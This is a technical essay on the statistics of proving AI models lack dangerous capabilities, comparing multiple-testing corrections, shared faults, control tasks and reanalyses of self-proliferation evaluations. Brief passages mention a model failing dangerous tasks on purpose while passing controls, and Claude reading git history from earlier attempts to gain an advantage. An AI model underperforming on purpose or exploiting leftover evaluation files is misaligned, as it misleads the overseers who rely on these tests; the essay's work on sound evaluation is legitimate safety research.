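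An evaluator tests a model on a suite of 20 tasks, with a tolerance of 5% and the same number of attempts, n, at each task. The model succeeds in about half of its attempts at five of the tasks and never succeeds at the other 15. The evaluator wants to clear those 15.

Without a correction to each bound, 59 attempts per task are enough. With the Bonferroni correction, 117 are needed. The all-or-nothing rule cannot clear any task, however many attempts are made, because five tasks have failed their tests.

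For an evaluator who uses priors, the five successes may make it more likely that some of the other 15 tasks are within reach. Under the shared prior, in which an unknown proportion of tasks, averaging 10%, is within reach, an all-zero record with 59 attempts per task leaves a 3.5% chance that at least one of the 20 is within reach. In the mixed record, the chance that at least one of the 15 is within reach can be as high as 17%. With independent priors of 10%, the successes don't affect the probabilities for the other tasks, and this chance is at most 8%.

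### Starting with the strongest result

The methods that follow all use p-values. A task's p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of successes if its true success rate were exactly 5%. After n attempts per task, it is 0.95^n for each of the 15 tasks with zero successes and close to 1 for the other five. The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with α/20, or 0.25%, and 0.95^n first falls below that at 117 attempts.

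Holm's *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (1979) showed that most of these thresholds can be looser. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m. If it passes, the evaluator clears that task and compares the next p-value with α/(m − 1), then the next with α/(m − 2), and so on until a p-value fails.

To see why this keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α, let t be the number of tasks whose true rates are at or above the tolerance. By the union bound, the chance that any of their p-values is α/t or less is at most α. If all their p-values are above α/t, the evaluator clears none of them. When the evaluator reaches the first of the t tasks, all t remain untested, so the threshold is α/t or lower. That task's p-value exceeds the threshold, and the evaluator stops. As with the Bonferroni correction, this argument holds for any dependence between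 the results.

Holm thought his method should replace the Bonferroni correction wherever people use it. His method helps when some results are much stronger than others. In his example of ten measurements, four effects are so large that a test will almost certainly find them, and his method raises the chance of detecting both of two smaller effects from 44% to 57%.

It doesn't help in the 20-task example. The 15 p-values are identical, so whichever one the evaluator tests first must still be below α/20, which requires 117 attempts. Unequal numbers of attempts would allow a small saving. If ten of the 15 tasks had 117 attempts each, those ten would pass first, and the other five would then need only 104 each.

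The method also cannot lower the bounds that the evaluator reports, because, as Holm noted, it gives no smaller confidence sets than the Bonferroni correction. It can test whether each rate is below a tolerance chosen in advance, but an evaluator who wants a simultaneous upper bound for every task still needs the Bonferroni formula.

### What the logarithm pays for

Hochberg (1988), in *A sharper Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance*, used the same thresholds but started with the largest p-value, which the evaluator compares with α. If it passes, the evaluator clears every task. If not, that task stays uncleared, and the evaluator compares the second-largest p-value with α/2, the third-largest with α/3, and so on until one passes. The evaluator then clears that task and every task with an equal or smaller p-value.

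In the example, the five successful tasks fail at α, α/2, α/3, α/4 and α/5. The next p-value belongs to one of the 15 and faces α/6, or 0.83%. It passes if n is at least 94, and the other 14 pass with it. In general, with s tasks that show many successes, the evaluator can clear the rest with

n = ln((s + 1)/α) / (−ln(1 − δ))

attempts per task, rounded up.

| Tasks with many successes | Attempts per task needed to clear the rest |
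|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 72 |
| 5 | 94 |
| 10 | 106 |
| 19 | 117 |

The total number of tasks does not appear in this formula. A suite of 1,000 tasks with five successful ones also needs 94 attempts per task, while the Bonferroni correction requires 194 because it allows for every task but one succeeding. The logarithm accounts for the extra attempts needed to keep claims about the unsuccessful tasks when others succeed, and it grows with the number of successful tasks the evaluator wants to tolerate. An evaluator who will tolerate none needs 59 attempts per task, and the method then clears either the whole suite or nothing, as the all-or-nothing rule does.

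The evaluator has to choose n without knowing how many tasks will succeed. With 94 attempts per task, a sixth successful task would lower the threshold to α/7, which requires 97 attempts, so the evaluator could clear none of the tasks.

This saving depends on an assumption that Holm's method does not need. Huang and Hsu explain in *Hochberg's step-up method* that the guarantee requires results that are independent or have a fairly strong form of positive dependence. With independent tasks, one of the hardest cases for 94 attempts per task is a model that cannot do 14 tasks and has a success rate of exactly 5% on six others. The evaluator makes a false clearance if any of those six shows no successes, which happens with probability 4.7%.

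### Limiting the share of false clearances

All of these corrections limit the chance of even one false clearance. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed instead limiting the average share of findings that are false. If an evaluator clears R tasks and V of those clearances are false, the share is V/R, or zero if R is zero. The *false discovery rate* is the average of this share over many repetitions.

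To keep the false discovery rate at or below α, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position i where the p-value is at most iα/m, and clears every task up to and including that position. In the example, the tasks with successes hold positions 16 to 20 and miss their thresholds. The threshold at position 15 is 15 × 5%/20, or 3.75%. The p-value of a task with no successes, 0.95^n, drops below this at 65 attempts.

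If k of the m tasks show no successes, the requirement is

(1 − δ)^n ≤ kα/m,

and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(m/(kα)) / (−ln(1 − δ)).

The number of attempts per task depends only on the ratio m/k, so it stops growing with m if a fixed share of tasks is unsuccessful. When that share is three quarters, the three methods compare as follows.

| Tasks | Tasks with no successes | Bonferroni | Hochberg | Benjamini and Hochberg |
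|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 117 | 94 | 65 |
| 200 | 150 | 162 | 136 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 207 | 180 | 65 |

If half the tasks show no successes, each of those needs 72 attempts, and if a tenth do, each needs 104. If only one task shows no successes, the number of attempts it needs again grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks, m. It is proportional to ln(m/α), the same as under the Bonferroni correction.

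If the evaluator clears every task with a p-value of a or less, the expected number of false clearances is at most ma, so when k tasks are cleared, ma/k is a rough upper estimate of the false share. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their procedure clears as many tasks as possible while keeping this estimate at or below α. With 65 attempts the estimate is 20 × 3.565%/15, or 4.8%, and with 59 it would be 6.5%. Their proof that the average false share stays within α assumes that results are independent.

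A trial of two treatments for heart attacks included 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events. The Bonferroni correction supported three differences between the treatments. The new procedure also supported a fourth, the reduction in deaths, because its p-value of 0.95% was below the 1.3% threshold for its rank among the p-values.

### Whether an average share is good enough

Benjamini and Hochberg recommended their criterion for screening, such as testing many chemicals to find possible drugs, where a few false leads do little harm if most leads are good. They wrote that controlling the family-wise error rate is important when one wrong inference is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong. This is usually true of a safety case. Wrongly stating that a model can't copy itself to an outside server does just as much harm when the statements about 14 other tasks are correct.

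The false discovery rate can be low even when a false clearance is fairly likely. Suppose the model cannot do 15 of the 20 tasks and has a success rate of exactly 5% on the other five. With 65 attempts per task, the procedure always clears the first 15, along with any of the five that happen to show no success. The chance of at least one false clearance is 17%. The false discovery rate, which is the average share of clearances that are false, is only 1%, because the procedure always clears 15 tasks correctly.

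Huang and Hsu use a more extreme version of this argument against the criterion in clinical trials. A rule that clears the same 20 tasks in every repetition and is right about 19 of them has a false discovery rate of 5%, although it wrongly clears the twentieth task every time. The Benjamini and Hochberg procedure is stricter because it never clears a task with a p-value above α, so the chance of wrongly clearing any particular task stays at or below 5%. But a developer could exploit it by padding the suite. Five tasks that matter would need 90 attempts each under the Bonferroni correction. If the developer adds 95 tasks that no current model could do, the Benjamini and Hochberg procedure needs only 60 attempts per task. If the true success rate is 5% on each of the five, the chance of at least one false clearance is then 21%.

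The average also includes repetitions in which the evaluator clears nothing, and counts their share as zero. If the model's true rate is 5% on every task, the procedure will rarely clear anything, but any clearances it does make will be false.

The criterion therefore seems reasonable for choosing which tasks to attempt more times in the next evaluation, where a mistake wastes some effort or delays a discovery. It seems too weak for a release decision that would be wrong if the model had even one of the capabilities.

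### Testing in a fixed order

An evaluator who can predict which tasks the model will fail can avoid the correction. Before testing, they rank the tasks from hardest to easiest for the model, perhaps using results from earlier models. They then test each task in turn at the full α, clearing it if all 59 attempts fail, and stop at the first task with a success.

To falsely clear any task, the evaluator must clear the first task in the order whose true success rate is at or above the tolerance. This happens with probability at most α, so the probability of any false clearance is also at most α.

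The proof makes no assumption about how results on different tasks are related. In the example, if the five tasks with successes come last, the evaluator clears the other 15 with 59 attempts each, or 885 in total, and finds a success soon after starting the sixteenth.

A bad order can leave the evaluator with few claims or none. If the first successful task is in fourth place, the evaluator clears three tasks and can claim nothing about the other 12 with zero successes. If a successful task is in first place, the evaluator clears none. A random order clears 2.5 tasks on average and has a one-in-four chance of clearing none. Moving the successful tasks to the end after seeing the results would restore the claims but remove the guarantee, because the order would then depend on the data.

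Scoring errors can also end the sequence too early. If 0.1% of attempts are wrongly scored as successes, a harmless model clears only about 11 of the 20 tasks on average. Allowing one success in 93 attempts per task raises the average to about 19.

*False Discovery Rate Control in Ordered Sequential Testing* (Grandhi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) credits this rule to Maurer and colleagues in 1995 and reviews later versions that continue after a task the evaluator can't clear. One is the *fallback procedure*, which *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020) attributes to Wiens (2003). Each task starts with its own part of the error allowance. If the evaluator clears a task, the allowance used for it is added to the next task's. If not, that allowance is lost. If the first task gets half of the 5% and the other 19 share the rest equally, the evaluator can clear the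 leading tasks with 72 attempts each. But the task after one that isn't cleared has only its own small part and needs 130 attempts.

Fixed-order testing has another weakness for safety cases. Its claims are most secure for the tasks that the evaluator thought the model was least likely to do. The tasks in doubt come later in the order, where an earlier success is more likely to prevent any claim about them.

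The table collects the requirements for clearing the 15 tasks in the example.

| Method | Attempts per task | What stays at or below 5% | Requires independent tasks or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59 | Chance of error on each task | No |
| Fixed order, successful tasks last | 59 | Chance of any false clearance | No |
| Benjamini and Hochberg | 65 | Average share of false clearances | Yes |
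| Hochberg | 94 | Chance of any false clearance | Yes |
| Bonferroni | 117 | Chance of any false clearance | No |
| Holm | 117 | Chance of any false clearance | No |
| All-or-nothing | Never clears them | Chance of any false clearance | No |

### Closed testing and pooled counts

Several of these methods are special cases of *closed testing*. For each group of tasks, from single tasks up to the whole suite, the evaluator tests at level α whether *every* task in the group could have a success rate at or above the tolerance. The evaluator clears a task only after rejecting this possibility for every group that contains the task. Twenty tasks form 1,048,575 groups, but shortcuts usually make it unnecessary to test them all.

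This needs no further correction. The evaluator can falsely clear a task only by wrongly rejecting the group of all tasks whose true rates are at or above the tolerance, and the probability of that rejection is at most α. Hommel (1988) showed that using a Bonferroni test for each group gives Holm's method.

If tasks are independent, the evaluator could instead add up the successes in each group. This makes much better use of an all-zero record. Three attempts at each of 20 tasks give 60 failures. If every task had a success rate of 5% or more, the probability of 60 failures would be at most 4.6%, so the evaluator can conclude that at least one rate is lower. With ten attempts per task, the evaluator can reject every group of six or more, and so claim that at most five tasks have rates of 5% or more. With 30 attempts per task, the evaluator can claim that at most one task has such a rate.

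These claims do not identify the tasks. To clear a particular task, the evaluator must also reject the group that contains it alone, which still takes 59 attempts. Statisticians call a method *consonant* if rejecting a group always lets the evaluator reject at least one of its members individually. *FACT* (2018) shows that closed tests based on summed evidence often lack this property. In *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, Goeman and Solari (2012) use the extra rejections to calculate limits on the number of false findings in any set. These limits remain valid even if the researcher chooses the set after seeing the data.

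In the mixed record, pooling can never clear any of the 15 unsuccessful tasks. When one of them is grouped with one of the five successful tasks, about a quarter of the attempts in the group succeed. This is far above 5%, so the evaluator cannot reject the group, and more attempts don't help because successes grow in the same proportion. Even across all 20 tasks, about 12.5% of attempts succeed. *An omnibus test for the global null hypothesis* (2017) describes the general pattern that combined tests do best when most or all of the effects are real, while tests based on individual results do best when few are.

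A few stray successes matter much less. With 59 attempts per task, the pooled method can clear every task with no successes as long as no other task has more than one. A pair of tasks with one success in 118 attempts has a p-value of 1.7%, and larger groups have even lower p-values. If 0.1% of attempts produce a false success, a harmless model will have at most one success on every task 97% of the time, and the evaluator then clears about 19 of the 20 tasks on average. The all-or-nothing rule with 59 attempts per task would clear the suite only 31% of the time. Pooling therefore looks like the better choice when the tasks are independent and the evaluator expects only scoring errors.

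### Dropping the successful tasks afterwards

A developer with the mixed record might remove the five tasks that had successes, describe the other 15 as an all-zero suite, and apply the all-or-nothing rule with 59 attempts per task. That developer would have made a claim after almost any result, and is in effect using the uncorrected rule, which clears every task with no successes.

If the model cannot do 14 of the tasks and succeeds exactly 5% of the time on each of the other six, the chance of a false clearance is 26%, compared with about 1 in 77 million under the proper all-or-nothing rule.

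Correcting only for the number of tasks with no successes is also not enough. If the true success rate is 5% on all 20 tasks, there is a 38% chance that exactly one shows no success in 59 attempts. A developer who corrected for only that one task would apply no correction and clear that task.

The FDA has taken a similar view of drug trials. In draft guidance quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, it wrote that analyses chosen after a trial has failed may suggest ideas for later tests but "do not yield definitive results".

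The evaluator may use the mixed record to decide what to test next, as long as the new claim rests only on new attempts. For example, ten screening attempts per task would almost certainly reveal the five tasks that succeed half the time. The evaluator could then define a new suite of the other 15 tasks and run 59 new attempts at each under the all-or-nothing rule. Screening takes 200 attempts and the second round takes 885, for a total of 1,085. The Bonferroni correction for the original 20 tasks would require 1,755 attempts on those 15 tasks alone.

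If another task succeeds in the second round, though, the evaluator has to withdraw the claim. Removing that task and running a third round gives the developer another chance to pass by luck, so the evaluator has to divide the error allowance among the planned rounds. With two rounds after screening, each round would need 72 attempts per task. The report should list the tasks removed in screening.

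### Adding attempts after seeing results

An evaluator can extend an unbroken run of failures without invalidating the result. After 59 attempts at each of the 20 tasks, the evaluator could make 58 more at each of the 15 tasks with no successes, and use the Bonferroni correction to clear those that reach 117 attempts without a success. This is equivalent to planning 117 attempts from the start, because any success would prevent a task from being cleared under either plan. Adding 58 attempts takes one fewer per task than starting again with 59 new ones, and a success on one task does not affect the claims about the others.

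The error grows when a task that has already shown a success can still pass after extra attempts. In the earlier example of permitted successes, a second chance to pass, with at most one success in 93 attempts, raised the error from 4.85% to about 7.5%. A third chance, with at most two successes in 124 attempts, would raise it to 9.3%, and each additional chance would raise it further.

The evaluator can fix this by planning the stages in advance and dividing the allowance among them. With two stages at 2.5% each, the task passes if the AI has no successes in 72 attempts or at most one in 110.

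A more flexible method lets the evaluator check after every attempt. The evaluator starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 after each failure and by 0.01/0.05 after each success, and clears the task if the score ever reaches 20. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 1% success rate divided by its probability at a 5% success rate. If the true rate is 5%, the score stays the same on average, and if the true rate is higher, it falls on average. A positive score that doesn't rise on average has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The evaluator can therefore stop or continue at any time, and the chance of clearing a task whose true success rate is 5% or higher remains at most 5%.

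With no successes, the score reaches 20 after 73 attempts, while the fixed plan needs 59. With one success it takes 113 attempts, and with two it takes 153. Clearing tasks from a list of 20 with the Bonferroni correction requires a score of 400, which takes 146 attempts with no successes.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses the same betting idea to decide when a developer has tested a system enough. It bounds the probability that the next session will reveal a kind of failure that testing has not yet found, and the bound remains valid however often the developer checks it. Because it concerns new kinds of failure, it does not replace a bound on the success rate for each task.

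## Whether results on different tasks depend on one another

Many of the calculations so far assume that results on different tasks are independent. Two tasks can have similar success rates without their results being dependent, so the assumption can hold for dangerous capabilities even though a model that can break into one server can probably break into another.

### Similar success rates

Suppose a model has a 5% success rate on each of two break-in tasks, and the evaluator starts every attempt afresh. The model has a 4.85% chance of failing all 59 attempts at one task. If it does, its chance of also failing all 59 attempts at the other is still 4.85%, just as a run of tails with one biased coin does not affect the tosses of another.

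The two results are correlated across models. Suppose half of all models have a success rate of 5% on both tasks and the other half can do neither. Then 52% of all models fail every attempt at the second task, compared with 96% of the models that failed every attempt at the first. An evaluator who starts from prior probabilities should use this correlation. A confidence bound concerns one model with fixed success rates, so the correlation does not affect it.

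Repeated attempts at a task can be used to predict new attempts only if the model and the rest of the test setup stay fixed. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, reports how often several attempts at a task all succeed. It notes that this rate estimates the chance that new attempts will all succeed only if attempts are independent and identically distributed, given the task and a fixed configuration.

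Similarity between tasks matters more if the evaluator wants to generalize beyond the suite. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated a model's answers to questions in 250 clusters, where questions in the same cluster were similarly hard. Allowing for the clusters made the standard error of the average score 1.4 to 2.1 times as large, so the questions provided only as much information as about a quarter to a half as many unrelated questions would. Likewise, failures on 20 versions of one break-in are weak evidence about other kinds of attack, though the bounds for those 20 tasks still hold.

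### Shared causes

Results depend on one another when something that varies between repetitions of the evaluation affects many attempts at once. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources as examples, and warns that attempts which fail because of the same limit, such as too little memory, are not independent. Shared files can also help a model. In some internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the git history (the record of code changes) from earlier attempts. A broken tool or a faulty grader can spoil many attempts together, and so can a refusal if later attempts continue the same conversation.

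The schedule of attempts determines which results a faulty session links. If each session contains one attempt at every task, a fault links results on different tasks, but the 59 attempts at any one task remain independent because each comes from a separate session. If the evaluator runs all 59 attempts at a task in one session, results on different tasks are independent but the attempts at each task are not. None of the methods is reliable with that schedule, because they all start from the probability (1 − p)^n for a single task, which assumes independent attempts.

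When the attempts at each task are independent, the methods still differ in what they need across tasks.

| Method | Needed across tasks | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction | Nothing | – |
| All-or-nothing rule | Nothing | – |
| Šidák correction | Independence or a suitable positive dependence | Chance of a false clearance slightly above 5% |
| Bound on the sum of the success rates | Independence | True sum many times the bound |

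*Asymptotic control of FWER under Gaussian assumption* (2020) explains that the Šidák correction is valid whenever the chance of avoiding every false clearance is at least the product of the separate chances, not only for the normal measurements in Šidák's theorem. *False Discovery Rate Computation* (2020) points out that the correction is too lenient under negative dependence. Tasks could be negatively dependent if they compete for a fixed amount of computing time, so that a long successful attempt at one leaves less for the others. The excess over the 5% target is tiny, though. By the union bound, the chance of any false clearance is at most m times the Šidák allowance, and that product stays below 5.13% for any number of tasks m.

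Positive dependence makes the Bonferroni correction more cautious than necessary, but doesn't invalidate it. Das and Bhandari (2023), in *Correction factor of FWER for normal distribution in nearly independent setup*, cite their earlier result that the family-wise error rate is at most about α(1 − ρ) for a large number of normal tests with the same correlation ρ between every pair. This bound is 2.5% when α is 5% and ρ is 0.5. *Some Asymptotic Results on Multiple Testing under Weak Dependence* (2026) describes later proofs that the error rate falls to zero as the number of tests grows, if all the correlations stay above some positive value.

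This extra caution disappears if the evaluator samples every attempt separately, because the tasks are then independent.

### Two studies of what happens without a correction

Mandujano Reyes also simulated four models with the same true ability answering the same 400 questions, and tested every pair for a difference at the 5% level. In 19.2% of 2,000 repetitions, at least one of the six tests wrongly found a difference. Six independent tests would do so 26.5% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduced the simulated rate to 4.2%.

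The uncorrected rate fell below 26.5% because the comparisons overlap. A lucky score for model A can produce false differences from both B and C. Mandujano Reyes links this overlap to a correlation of 0.5 between the models' chances of answering each question correctly. That correlation probably matters little, because subtracting two models' scores on the same question cancels what they have in common, and six comparisons among four equally able models have an error rate of about 20% even without the correlation. Six capability tasks with separate attempts have no such overlap. If the true rate were 5% on all six, an evaluator who made 59 attempts at each and applied no correction would make at least one false clearance 25.8% of the time.

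*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer only when they are confident enough. For each group of questions, the researchers chose a confidence threshold at which the Clopper-Pearson bound on the error rate was at most 10%, with or without a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups. They split the questions at random 500 times, using one half to set the thresholds and the other to test them. They counted a split as a violation if the overall error rate on the answered questions in the test half exceeded 10%.

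On a science test with five groups, there were no violations with or without the correction. On a test with 57 subjects, removing the correction raised the violation rate from 0.6% to 14.0%.

The number of groups may explain only part of this contrast. The five groups overlapped heavily, since two each contained every question and the other three divided the same questions by difficulty. On the larger test, the model answered at most about 1.8% of the questions, so a few wrong answers could push the error rate above 10%. Salem and colleagues treat that result as support for the theory, not as a realistic use of the model. They also found no violations in 500 splits and used the rule of three to put an upper bound of 0.6% on the violation rate. But every split reshuffles the same questions, so the bound applies only to that pool of questions.

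Neither study examined all-zero capability records. For those records, the exact formula already gives the error rate if attempts are independent, and the main uncertainty is how likely a shared fault is.

### The limit set by a common fault

Suppose that with probability r a fault makes every attempt in an evaluation fail, and that otherwise the attempts are independent. For one task with success rate p, the probability of n failures and no successes is

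r + (1 − r)(1 − p)^n.

More attempts shrink the second term, but the total never falls below r, however capable the model is. The broken tool server described earlier is an example. If r is 5%, no number of attempts can give more than 95% confidence that the model's success rate is below a chosen tolerance. Correcting for the number of tasks does not help, because the fault affects every attempt at every task.

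*Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes the reverse of this limit for agents that must complete a long chain of steps. If outcomes cluster by session, the chance of completing a very long chain approaches the chance of getting a session in which every step works.

A less common fault uses up part of the error allowance. The table shows how many attempts are needed to clear a task at a tolerance of 5% with 95% confidence. Under the all-or-nothing rule, each task in a suite needs that same number of attempts.

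| Probability of a common fault | Attempts per task |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59 |
| 1% | 63 |
| 2% | 68 |
| 4% | 89 |
| 4.9% | 134 |
| 5% | No number is enough |

With the Bonferroni correction and 100 tasks, a fault that has a 1% chance of occurring raises the chance of wrongly clearing any particular task to at least 1%, which is 20 times the 0.05% allowed. But the fault affects all the tasks at once, so it adds only about one percentage point to the family-wise error rate. Making 153 attempts per task instead of 149 brings that rate back below 5%.

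Separate faults are more likely to cause at least one false claim in a list. Suppose each of the 100 tasks has an independent 1% chance of having a grader that rejects every success, and the model's true success rate is at least 5% on every task. The chance of at least one false clearance is then at least 63%, however many attempts the evaluator makes. Under the all-or-nothing rule with 59 attempts per task, that chance is at most 5.8%.

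Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that each attempt at a task has the same chance of success whatever the evaluator has observed so far. This assumption fails badly when a common fault is possible, because each failure makes a fault more likely. Suppose the initial chance of a fault (r) and the model's success rate without one (p) are both 5%. After 59 failures, there is a 52% chance that the evaluation is faulty, so the next attempt has only a 2.4% chance of success. If p were 50% and r stayed the same, ten failures would make a fault 98% likely.

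Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails a task in many attempts without a single success, the task is usually broken and the agent is not incapable. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed such errors and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%. Anthropic's advice is for developers whose tasks are meant to be solvable, so it applies less directly to dangerous tasks, where a real inability is more plausible.

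Faults that affect attempts independently are much less serious than faults that affect many at once. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a fault, a success rate of 5% falls to 4.75%, and the evaluator needs 62 attempts instead of 59. Evaluators therefore need to know whether faults occur together. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, tool or runtime faults caused about 5% of failures overall. On one of its two exams, they caused 15.9% of failures in the first run, but 8.2% and 7.8% in the next two. Some of these faults may have occurred in batches, though three runs are too few to be sure.

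### Separate runs and control tasks

Spreading the attempts over separate runs, each with a new session and restarted tools, weakens the limit. If each of J runs has an independent probability r of being faulty, the chance that all of them are faulty is r^J. With r at 5%, the evaluator can clear a task at a tolerance of 5% as follows.

| Separate runs | Attempts per run | Total attempts per task |
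|---|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough | – |
| 2 | 34 | 68 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 62 | 1 | 62 |

Most of the benefit comes from the second run. But restarting doesn't help if the same mistake in the grading code affects every run.

To catch such faults, the evaluator can include *control tasks*, which the model should pass if everything is working. If it normally passes a control 90% of the time, it would fail three control attempts in a row only 0.1% of the time in a working evaluation, so three failures in a row almost certainly indicate a problem. If controls reveal four out of five faults and r is 5%, the probability of an undetected fault falls to 1%, and 62 attempts in a single run are enough.

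The controls need to use the same tools, grading code and sessions as the dangerous tasks, and the evaluator should mix them among those tasks because a tool may break halfway through. The controls should also resemble the dangerous tasks, because a model that refuses anything like a cyberattack will still pass an arithmetic control. An easy break-in that the model is known to be able to do would reveal the refusal. Deliberate underperformance is another shared cause of failure, but controls may miss it because a model could pass them and still fail the dangerous tasks on purpose.

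Controls can also miss a mistake in the grader for a particular task. To catch such mistakes, Anthropic recommends submitting a *reference solution*, an output known to work, to the grader. If the grader accepts it, the task is solvable and the grader can recognize at least one success. The grader may still reject other valid solutions, so the evaluator should also read some of the failed attempts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends recording the grader's input, scoring rules and decision with each submission. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses logs this way to check whether a run of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, worked as intended.

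If the controls fail or the logs show a fault, the evaluator can discard the affected failures and replace them with new attempts. This doesn't weaken the bound, because it only gives the model more chances to succeed. The evaluator has to count a success on a dangerous task even if the controls failed in the same run.

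## The methods applied to published capability evaluations

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) reports all-zero records in enough detail to apply these methods. It tested Google models that newer ones have long since replaced. Some of its tasks concerned *self-proliferation*, such as whether an AI agent could set up its own infrastructure or acquire resources.

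### Ten failures at each of four milestones

Phuong and colleagues divided each long task into ordered milestones and tested each one separately, starting from a state prepared as though the agent had already passed the earlier ones. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided attempts at every milestone, according to a reanalysis by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues. Each model therefore had no successes in 40 attempts.

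Phuong and colleagues used 97.5% confidence, so α is 2.5%. Without a correction, the upper bound for each milestone is 1 − 0.025^(1/10), or 30.8%. The Bonferroni correction lowers α to 0.625% for each milestone, which raises the bound to 39.8%.

The chance that the agent passes all four milestones in one run is more important. If success at each milestone is independent of the others, this chance is the product of the four success rates. The same 40 failures give very different upper bounds on it.

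| Calculation | Upper limit on passing all four in one run |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four Bonferroni bounds | 2.5%, or 1 in 40 |
| Multiply the four uncorrected bounds | 0.9%, or 1 in 110 |
| Uniform priors, as in the original paper | Below 1 in 2,700 |
| Joint region for all four rates | 1 in 16,600 |
| Joint region, without assuming independent milestones | 8.8%, or 1 in 11 |

The first limit is valid but very loose. It allows all four rates to be 39.8% at once, and at those rates the probability of 40 straight failures is about 1 in 655 million. The second limit is also valid at 97.5% confidence, as long as the evaluators would have claimed nothing if any attempt had succeeded. If the product exceeds 0.9%, at least one rate must exceed 30.8%, and the agent would then fail all ten attempts at that milestone less than 2.5% of the time.

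The joint region contains every combination of success rates that the 40 failures, taken together, don't rule out. The product of these rates is largest in this region when each rate is 8.8%, which gives 1 in 16,600.

The Bayesian limit is about six times higher because of its prior. A uniform prior starts with an average success rate of 50% at each milestone, and ten failures only partly offset this. The posterior still gives a 42% probability to combinations of rates outside the joint region. A different prior can make the Bayesian limit the lower of the two. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, which lowers the limit to about 1 in 30,000. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues decline to compare their results with the original Bayesian figure because a posterior probability does not limit how often a procedure errs at each fixed success rate.

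Whether results at different milestones are independent matters far more than any of these choices. If one hidden condition decides the result at every milestone, the record shows only that the chance of passing all four is below 8.8%.

The limits also assume that the reader chose "Implement paper" from the several self-proliferation tasks for some reason other than its lack of successes. If there were five tasks to choose from, dividing the 2.5% among them would raise the joint-region limit from 1 in 16,600 to about 1 in 4,200.

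### From one run to many attempts

An agent in use could keep trying, so Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts it could make before its chance of completing "Implement paper" might reach 1%. An attempt is one try at one milestone. They kept the 97.5% confidence level and used the joint region. The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass all four milestones in a row. In B attempts, a run of four successes can end on any of B − 3 attempts. By the union bound, the chance of completion is at most B − 3 times the chance of passing all four milestones in one run. With a limit of 1 in 16,600 on the chance of passing all four in one run, the chance of completion is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts.

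A computer-assisted proof extends the number to 185. The simple count includes some impossible runs, because a run of four can begin only after the agent has returned to the start. The limit is 166 complete runs, each ending at the first failure or at completion.

If the agent keeps each milestone it passes, it needs four successes in total, with any number of failures between them, so the same record supports only ten attempts. At a success rate of 8.8% per milestone, the agent would almost certainly finish within 185 attempts. To show that the risk of completion is below 1% over 185 attempts, the evaluator would need about 206 failures at each milestone instead of ten.

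A coding agent that saves its work to disk is probably closer to this second case, so relying on the more reassuring figure of 185 requires evidence that failures erase progress. When Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues varied the number of milestones, the number of failures and the required confidence, the number of attempts allowed was always larger if failures erased progress, by a factor of 2 to about 7,200.

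Both results also rely on the untested assumption that success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as those in real use. The assumption could be false if, for example, an agent understands working files it built itself better than ones the evaluators gave it.

### When the agent can take another route

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the milestone method on tasks that models could sometimes complete, which let them compare its estimates with real success rates. They ran GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo on ten tasks, mostly from the GAIA benchmark. For each task they made 100 complete runs and 100 attempts at each milestone.

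When a complete run counted as successful only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone, in order, the real success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for just one of the ten tasks. When any run with the right final answer counted, the real rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated success.

The method misses successes that don't follow the order of steps the evaluators wrote down. An agent can fill in a crossword in many orders, for example, but the method measures only one of them. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps depended on one another, which should have favoured the method. They expect the bias to be worse on complex real tasks, such as finding bugs in a large program.

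Neither more attempts at each milestone nor a correction for the number of milestones would remove this bias. Complete runs would avoid it, but they provide much less evidence about rare successes. Ten failed complete runs still leave an upper bound of 30.8% on the success rate. Lowering that bound to 1 in 16,600 at the same confidence would take about 61,000 failed complete runs. The 40 milestone attempts can replace those runs only if the agent has no other route and the milestones are independent.

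Phuong and colleagues used another method for tasks that a model couldn't complete even with milestones. At each step, the model produces several possible actions, and a human expert goes through them from most to least probable and chooses the first that seems to help. If the expert chooses the action in position i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)).

Even when the first action is always good enough, this halves the estimate at every step. After ten steps the estimate is 1 in 1,024, although the model might nearly always succeed without help. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates correlated little with real success rates and were always too low. They suggest adapting rare-event simulation methods from physics and engineering. For an inability argument, the expert method seems worse than a weak bound, because its underestimates make the model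 look safer than it is.

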